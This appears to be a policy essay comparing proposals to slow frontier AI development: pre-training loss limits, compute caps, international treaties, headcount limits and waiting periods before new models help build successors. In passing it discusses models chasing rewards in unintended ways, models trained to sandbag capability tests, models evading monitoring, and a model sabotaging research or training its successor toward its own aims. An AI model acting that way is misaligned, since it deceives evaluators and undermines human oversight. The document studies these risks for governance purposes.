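Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss records only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and completing tasks. This can make it much more capable with almost no change in the earlier loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

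| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 at nearly equal loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could game the number by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third is that if only pre-training had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that the riskier stage, because a badly designed task can teach a model to chase the reward in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*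 (2026).

The first objection is strong against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements", so the two men may differ mainly over how much a limit should depend on loss. Pre-training has also become more important again. thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing that loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, but then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. A loss limit would have missed most of the progress up to GPT-5.2 but caught much more of the progress from there to GPT-6.2.

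Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first measure covers reinforcement learning, but a regulator would learn the result only after the company had trained the model. A company might also train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

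A ceiling on research compute avoids both the gap in coverage and the delay, because reinforcement learning uses chips and the auditor can count them before the model is finished. But the ceiling becomes less effective over time, since the same number of chips can produce more each year. The August proposal therefore uses both measures. Companies must keep to a set compute share, and the government uses capability tests to decide when to change it.

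Ideally, the group would limit risk directly rather than compute. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1 per cent a month. In the group's example, a well-run version cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. Such a rule would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a dangerous model, which a compute ceiling would not. But it would depend on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for lower estimates. A hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The group acknowledges that a ceiling on the share of compute is cruder but harder to abuse, because it applies equally to every frontier company and makes corruption easier to detect.

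## Proposed international limits on training runs and chip clusters

Limits on research at American companies would not apply in Chinese data centres, so three detailed proposals would limit AI computing across countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would ban large training runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow much larger runs but also cap how fast a finished system can work. The AI Futures Project would let computing grow enormously, but under tradable allowances and joint American and Chinese control. All three aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, already had a worldwide ban on large training runs as its main provision.

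### MIRI: no new runs above 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Developers have already passed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could still use both models, because the ban covers only new training. Developers could also keep building specialised systems, such as those that drive cars.

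The coalition would track down existing AI chips and move them into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s together, or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each does roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so 16 could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. A small unmonitored group could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would find it much harder to break the ban.

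The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling threefold a year. If that continued, the coalition would have to cut the limit of 16 chips to about five after one year, and to a single chip after two and a half, to keep restricting the same level of capability. It would soon have to police home computers. Progress can also jump with little warning, as when the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

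The coalition could change both figures later. It would lift the restrictions only when conditions were safer, which might take decades. One possible requirement is that researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

How much existing AI use could continue depends on when governments sign an agreement. If a company had by then trained a model that was dangerous just to run, or that could do much of AI research itself, the signatories would have to control inference as well as training.

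### Aguirre: a higher ceiling and a speed limit

Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap on the total computing behind any model's output. The cap would start at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's proposed limit for a training run. No system had used that much when Aguirre wrote in 2025, so every existing model could have stayed in use and the next ones could have been larger.

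Another cap would limit a system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, which Aguirre roughly equates to 100,000 H100s. Without this cap, a company could link a vast number of copies of a permitted model into one very fast system. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

Aguirre wants the chips themselves to help enforce the limits. A regulator could license a chip for a small amount of computing at a time and switch it off by withholding the next licence. It could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips can connect to each other. To check a chip's location, the regulator could send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby.

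The training limit now looks too high to slow the frontier much, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than a tenth of it. Aguirre describes a compute limit as "a somewhat blunt tool" that is unlikely to prevent socially disruptive AI unless it is quite low. He therefore also proposes a licensing system and strict legal liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

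He calls both caps adjustable and expects them to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper. Better algorithms might also force governments to lower the caps. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would offset the thousandfold gap between his cap and MIRI's in a little over six years. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce what takes 10^27 today.

### Plan A: growth under traded allowances

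Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of Plan A in July. The plan is a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan's writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo.

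Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If either country hid the other 1.5 per cent, it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead with them.

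Existing companies carry on training models and selling them to businesses, but only from the monitored data centres. A limit on capability rises over time, at the same rate and on the same day for both countries. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause the limit at about the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work on alignment.

The allowances regulate the economy that develops around these models. In a cap-and-trade scheme, a government sets a total, divides it into allowances and lets holders trade them, as Alaska's halibut fishermen do with their quotas. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in Plan A use such a scheme for compute to limit growth to one doubling a year. They apparently mean economic growth, which reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33 in the story. The proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens, so governments presumably sell the allowances.

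Trading allowances moves compute to whoever will pay most for it, but only the cap on the total limits how much is used. The price of allowances also rewards companies that do more with each chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a trading scheme to encourage this efficiency, in order to reduce energy use and help academics and small companies compete. Rewarding efficiency is a drawback for a government trying to limit capability, because a more efficient method gets more capability out of a fixed allowance.

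Plan A tries to deal with this by regulating methods as well. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish what they find, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Publication is supposed to weaken the incentive to search, since a company cannot keep a discovery to itself. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, as conceding in a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress depends mostly on regulation.

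Ordinary computers could become a gap in the scheme if manufacturers made many more of them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A might require allowances for consumer chips too if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level. Manufacturers could avoid this by redesigning the chips to be useless for training AI.

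| | MIRI draft | Aguirre | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | A shared limit on capability |
| Limit on hardware or speed | 16 H100s outside monitored sites | 10^20 FLOP/s for one system | Traded compute allowances |
| Research on better methods | Partly banned | Allowed | Allowed, but companies must publish it and may not use all of it |
| Existing AI use | Continues | Continues | Continues and grows, in monitored sites |
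| Change over time | Adjustable, ends when conditions are safe | Adjustable, may have to tighten | Rises, pauses in the mid-2030s, rises again from about 2040 |

### Thirty-six innovations, tested against a cap

The three plans differ most over research, so it matters how far a limit on compute alone would slow the discovery of better methods. Peter Barnett, one of the four people who wrote MIRI's draft, had studied this question in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which estimated how much computing it took to develop 36 innovations in pre-training.

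He found them by working backwards from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. Both build on earlier models, so he also examined LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He included only methods the developers had used, and left out others even if researchers cited them often.

For each innovation, he took the paper that introduced it and estimated the total operations needed to train every model in the paper, including those trained only to test one component. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations a second). Some papers gave too little detail for one figure or the other, and a few researchers supplied numbers privately.

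| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

ZeRO shows why it matters whether a cap limits operations or chips. It gives the same mathematical result as the method it replaced, so its inventors could show that it worked without training a whole model, but they needed a large number of chips to test it. A cap on operations would have allowed this work, while a cap of eight H100s, or about 8,000 TFLOP/s, would have prevented it. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

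Barnett tested FLOP caps and hardware caps. A FLOP cap gives a researcher or company a budget for a period, such as 10^21 operations a month. A hardware cap limits the chips they may own and use. A cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s, for example, would allow five H100s. At full speed, those five chips would do about 13 times as many operations in a month as that FLOP cap allows.

Barnett then counted the innovations whose recorded compute fell under each possible cap. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit on operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites is twice as high, so by the same count it would have stopped at most about half of the innovations. That helps to explain why MIRI's draft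 also restricts research.

The result may not hold for future discoveries, because new methods are taking more compute to develop. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend lasts until 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. A cap at that level would be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025, and it might slow progress.

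### What the catalogue leaves out

Published papers usually leave out failures and false starts, so the compute Barnett counted is a lower bound on what the researchers used. The count also leaves out earlier work that the papers relied on and, in many cases, later tests at larger scale. A method that took little compute to invent may have taken a great deal to confirm. The caps might therefore have stopped more than half of the methods.

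Other gaps bias the result in the opposite direction. Researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments, abandoned weak ideas sooner or left their hardware running for longer. They might also have looked for ideas that suited small machines. The catalogue cannot show these responses because it records what people did when compute was plentiful.

It also counts every innovation equally. Half of the innovations could account for most of the gain in efficiency or very little of it, and Barnett left measuring their contributions to future work. The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggests that these differences matter a lot, because the Transformer's advantage grew with model size. Its inventors used eight of the chips available in 2017, so someone could still have invented it under a tight cap on training, but nobody would have gained its full benefit.

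The sample is also narrow, covering pre-training but not reinforcement learning, where developers now make much of their progress. It omits whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its own model, which may reflect whom its researchers cite more than where ideas come from. The study is good evidence that many useful methods took little compute to find, but much weaker evidence about how fast the whole field would move under a cap.

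### Growth that waits for the cap to end

If a cap restricts only the use of discoveries and chips, a developer can accumulate both and use them as soon as the cap ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which slows software progress from about 2030 but lets hardware grow.

By the plan's own figures, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. That makes it roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor K, then:

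speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ K)

| Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5× | 73 days |
| 100× (2033) | 25× | 15 days |
| 10,000× (2040) | 625× | 14 hours |

The last row extrapolates a rough estimate over four tenfold steps, so the 14-hour figure is unreliable. But even a much weaker effect could leave other governments far less time to respond than the one-year breakout time in the Iran deal.

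Unused algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, the consortium's list of forbidden methods would be public, and a company or government that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once. More countries would also have enough chips to attempt this. Forethought expects this to make the pause less stable, because a government that feared a rival's sudden breakout would be tempted to move first.

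How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have ended in disaster, a faster one later would be little worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the plan could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

MIRI's draft agreement would allow less potential for this kind of growth to build up, because its ban on research would leave fewer unused methods. The chips would remain in place, however, and Scher and colleagues accept that a country might therefore be able to break out of the agreement quickly. Aguirre's caps apply to each model and each running system, so companies could keep accumulating chips.

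### A threat to destroy the data centres

Plan A would keep each country's computing where its rival can destroy it. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips work only while they receive coded permission from the other side. If one government breaks the agreement, the other stops sending permission and bombs the data centres. Plan A calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

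Forethought doubts that such limits could be enforced. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its models to another site. The violator might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips or sent troops to guard the buildings that house them.

The biggest doubt is whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to strike first, but this agreement holds only if each side is willing to strike. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could leave them alone and join the race. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought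 suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies.

Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A, though it is unsure which approach is better. Under this approach, governments would ban new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. The main argument is that this choice is easier to undo. Governments can build more data centres if software progress proves too risky, but they would be very reluctant to demolish data centres if they had built too many. However, software is easier to steal or leak than hardware, so secret projects would benefit from the permitted research. Barnett's catalogue strengthens this concern, because a group with eight chips could have developed about half of the innovations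 it lists. Capability that comes from larger models may also be safer, because developers can keep the models' reasoning in readable language.

### Dismantling the chip supply

A more drastic proposal, from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, is for the United States, its allies and China to destroy many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories, the machines that print advanced chips and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams. The plan would deliberately cause the kind of loss that Sheffield's armour makers suffered as a side effect of the battleship holiday, when they lost their plant and skilled men.

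The commenter expects that if the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again, giving them time to negotiate a new agreement. MIRI's draft gives a similar estimate of a decade or more. The commenter also thinks governments would be better at controlling factories than algorithms. An official can see whether a factory is running, but might spend months arguing with a foreign regulator over whether a company had published enough about a new training method.

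A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of monitored data centres, but might gain a great deal in a world without any. By 2040 it could have made its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient while the official negotiations dragged on. The commenter put the chance of spies finding such a project at over 70 per cent, and added that AI chips mostly fail after about five years, so it would struggle to keep running. Both were guessing, and the AI Futures Project member admitted that the group's own model of secret projects did not settle the matter.

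Dismantling would also do more damage to existing AI use than any of the three plans. If the chips wear out in about five years and nobody can replace them, the services that run on them will shrink and eventually stop. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place partly so that people could keep the benefits of current models. They were also optimistic that strong verification, with governments willing to enforce it, could stop a country from breaking out.

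## Headcount limits when AI does part of the research

The international plans limit training runs and chips but not the number of people an AI company may employ. Proposals to cap research staff are rare. The AI Futures Project lists "AI researchers (i.e. the humans doing AI R&D)" among the things a government could target, but does not recommend targeting them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, divides 23 policy ideas on automated AI research into seven groups, and none of the groups' titles mentions staff numbers. One likely reason staff caps are rarely proposed is that AI systems now do part of the research, so a cap on people covers less of the work every year. Some proposals therefore restrict which AI models may do research.

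### Five times the staff, 45 times the code

Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is about 2.7-fold a year, somewhat faster than the estimate for OpenAI. The totals cover the whole company, including sales and operations. In March 2025 Amodei warned employees that automation might lead Anthropic to slow its hiring, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), but the company kept hiring quickly.

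Claude's share of the work grew even faster. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

If the number of engineers grew in line with total staff, Anthropic's code output rose about 250-fold, or eight doublings. If a government had frozen the engineering staff at the end of 2024 and each engineer had still become 45 times as productive, output would have doubled five and a half times instead. The freeze would have prevented less than a third of the doublings.

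The amount of code written is a poor measure of research, because a model can write thousands of lines from which nobody learns anything. Anthropic also uses its own models to estimate how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer, gives the figure as 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February.

METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that capability was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of that gain came from AI helping researchers, and much less from AI working alone. Since people still direct most of the work, limiting their number would slow it.

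The spending figures support the same conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic's internal Claude use, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly personnel costs for the first time. The comparison overstates Claude use relative to staff, because list prices are probably higher than Anthropic's computing costs and the personnel figure excludes pay in shares. But the value of internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, far too much for a change in accounting to reverse.

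### How well chips replace people

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one for AI research is:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is the effective amount of research. K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of one input can largely do without more of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much research gets done. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

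Take equal weights, so γ is 0.5, and hold K at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100:

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98

If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25

| Research labour L, with K = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

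With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however many researchers the company adds. Compute and labour have equal weights, so the table also describes a headcount cap. If a law held L at 1 while the company bought a hundred times as much compute, output would double with σ at 0.5 and rise thirtyfold with the higher σ. A staff limit could therefore restrain a company very well or hardly at all, depending on σ.

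### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that a company will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and that σ determines how much more. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by 2 per cent.

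The first version of the model uses research compute as K and gives a σ of 2.58. With that value, the formula above implies that a company with fixed staff and a hundred times the compute would do about 35 times as much research. The second version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra compute cannot replace researchers at all.

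The two results disagree because the second version measures compute by the number of large experiments it can run. Whitfill and Wu divide a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training, because they assume that researchers need to test ideas on models almost as big as the best ones. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies moved their spending from staff to compute, as they would if compute could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept shifting spending towards experiments even as these became relatively more expensive, which suggests that staff were not a good substitute for experiments.

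It is hard to choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should not have changed σ, and it did. The first estimate also depends on how one prices compute. An alternative method lowers it to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes, though Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results.

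The second estimate has a more serious weakness. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The same compute figure then appears on both sides of the regression, which can relate relative prices only to differences in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The staff figures are also rough because they do not separate researchers from other employees.

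The value of σ also affects whether a hardware freeze would be enough without a limit on labour. In Whitfill and Wu's model, φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. With compute fixed and AI able to do all the research, runaway progress requires:

φ > 1, if σ < 1

φ + λ > 1, if σ > 1

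They find the first condition fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed human workforce could set off an intelligence explosion unaided. If σ is low, a hardware freeze would probably prevent runaway progress, and a staff cap would add little protection. If σ is high, a hardware freeze might fail, and governments would have more reason to limit labour, but by then AI might be doing most of that labour.

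### When AI joins the workforce

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. For the years after AI can fully replace a researcher, they extend the definition of labour:

L = H + (A × K_inf) ÷ c

H is the number of human researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, K_inf is the compute for running models, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. A headcount cap limits only H. If a company had 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more, a law that halved the human staff would reduce its research labour by 5 per cent. The company could make up the loss by running about 6 per cent more AI researchers.

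Today's systems do only some of a researcher's tasks, so people are still a bottleneck. Tadepalli derives an upper limit for this situation. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest, then even with unlimited compute for the automated tasks:

research capacity ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here L is human labour alone, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. The formula holds when σ is below 1. It gives the most that a fixed human staff could achieve with AI, as a multiple of what the same people could do without it:

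| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0.2 | Limit if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4× | 4× |
| 80% | 7.5× | 25× |
| 90% | 18× | 100× |
| 99% | 316× | 10,000× |

The limit is proportional to the number of people, so halving the staff would halve it. A headcount cap would still have some effect as long as any essential task needed a person. But the limit rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. To keep it unchanged as the automated share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, a government would have to cut the permitted staff to a twenty-fifth of its original size if σ is 0.5, or to between a seventh and an eighth if σ is 0.2. Fishing regulators faced a similar problem when boats improved, though it developed more slowly.

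Actual capacity would be lower than these limits, because no company has unlimited compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with data and the compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. A headcount cap tightens only the labour bottleneck, so it would have little immediate effect at a company whose researchers were already waiting for compute.

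### Making new models wait

Another option is to limit the quality of AI labour. As an alternative to its minimum shares of compute, the AI Futures Project proposes letting companies use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. A stricter version would ban AI from AI research entirely, and another would exclude any model above a set score on a capability test.

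The group gives several reasons for an age limit. A model capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to serve the model's own aims, would start doing research later. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, so outsiders would have time to respond. The rule would also be a small burden if AI speeds up research only slightly, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast might accept it. The group forecasts that an age limit would allow faster progress than the compute shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where the group most wants extra time.

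Amodei has proposed that American law require a shorter wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a more capable model may help improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that AI cannot yet build its successors without people but may soon be able to. He also thinks even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait.

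The length of the wait matters because it sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, in which a new model finishes training, waits, and then helps to build a successor. The last column of the table is based on a building time of 90 days after the wait, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Rule | Wait | Most rounds a year if building took no time | Rounds a year if building takes 90 days |
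|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | No limit | 4.1 |
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | 14 days | 26 | 3.5 |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 4 to 6 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| AI Futures Project's proposal | 9 months | 1.3 | 1.0 |

At present speeds, a 14-day wait would make little difference, but it would matter more if building a successor ever took only weeks. The nine-month rule would slow the cycle even now. Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in about half a year. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to do that work with models from the previous year, so much of the rise would probably have come later.

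Research would continue during the wait, because the company could still use older models and run as many copies of them as its chips allowed. An age limit would therefore hold back the models but not their number, the reverse of SALT, which froze the number of launchers and let the missiles improve. The age limit would also need a rule for updates. If a company retrained a ten-month-old model on new data, a regulator would have to decide whether the result counted as ten months old or new.

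In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), had made a more demanding proposal that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should keep its own staff from using that model. Howard himself does not want a slowdown and would prefer to make self-improving AI widely available. He objected that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

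### Who decides what counts as safety work

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety research. Without an exemption, a waiting period would take the best tools away from the people trying to make the new model safe. Tech Trenches objects that the line between exempt and forbidden work is one "which the company draws for itself". Amodei allows in his essay that an evaluator could judge that line. But according to Tech Trenches, the essay does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs use the new model or publishes the record.

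Many projects advance both safety and capabilities. A better method for finding a model's mistakes can make the model safer and also supply a training signal that makes it more capable. A researcher who wanted to use the new model would have an incentive to describe such a project as safety work.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to read the exemption broadly. In its listing documents, it tells investors that internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement and says the company claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, and Tech Trenches applies his argument to the 14 days.

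The AI Futures Project would have auditors decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. It favours exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests allowing AI to do safety research only on compute whose results the company must publish. Competitors would then see any capabilities work that the company called safety research.

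The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help to enforce a waiting period as well as a compute ceiling, because they record which AI agent started each job. An auditor could search the logs for jobs started by models still in their waiting period and examine only those. The model's age would be easy to verify, but the auditor would still have to judge the purpose of the work. thezvi doubts that companies' own risk reports can settle such questions, since a company could probably game the reports if it wanted to.

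### The case for counting people

The best argument for a headcount limit is that experienced researchers are scarce and slow to replace. A company can order more chips, but a researcher can take years to learn which ideas deserve a large experiment. If AI lacks this judgement, research will still need people who have it, and capping their number would hold back all the work that depends on them. The effect would be weaker at first, because a company would keep its best researchers and let others go, much as Seeckt selected recruits strictly for his small army.

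People are also easier to count than computing jobs. Employees have contracts and appear on the payroll, so an auditor could count them without reading a company's code or its customers' conversations. The ceiling on technical staff time at America's defence research centres shows that such a limit can work for years when a sponsor approves each project. An AI company would have no such sponsor, and a legal cap would have to include contractors too.

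The harder problem is deciding whom to count. A cap on all staff would also limit safety researchers and salespeople, while a cap on capabilities researchers would require drawing the same disputed line as the waiting period. Staff can also cross that line quickly. InfoCom reports that when Anthropic delayed its next large training run, it moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are due to follow. Such transfers would immediately free places under a cap on capabilities researchers, and the company could move the same people back if the cap ended.

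Employees can also report violations. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, though it would prefer auditors as well. If a secret project needs hundreds of researchers, any of them could expose it, and the open letter on slowing AI suggests that many employees are willing to speak up.

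A tight headcount cap could weaken the safeguard of having employees who can see what a company is doing. If a company replaced most of its researchers with AI agents, fewer people would see its work, and those who remained might be the ones most loyal to its plans. This is a reason to require that people review important research, which might mean setting a minimum number of staff as well as a maximum.

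## Competition between companies and with China

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their own work in 2026, but their policies let them carry on if a rival does. The United States government has restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy but has set no ceiling for American companies. Many people in Washington fear that such a ceiling would let China take the lead, so the size and source of the American lead matter.

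### Why no company wants to slow down first

A company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that this keeps companies racing even if they all think a slowdown would be safer. She expects the pressure to grow as AI takes over research. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but if a rival's AI systems did research at four times the present speed, it would fall behind by four months of progress at today's pace.

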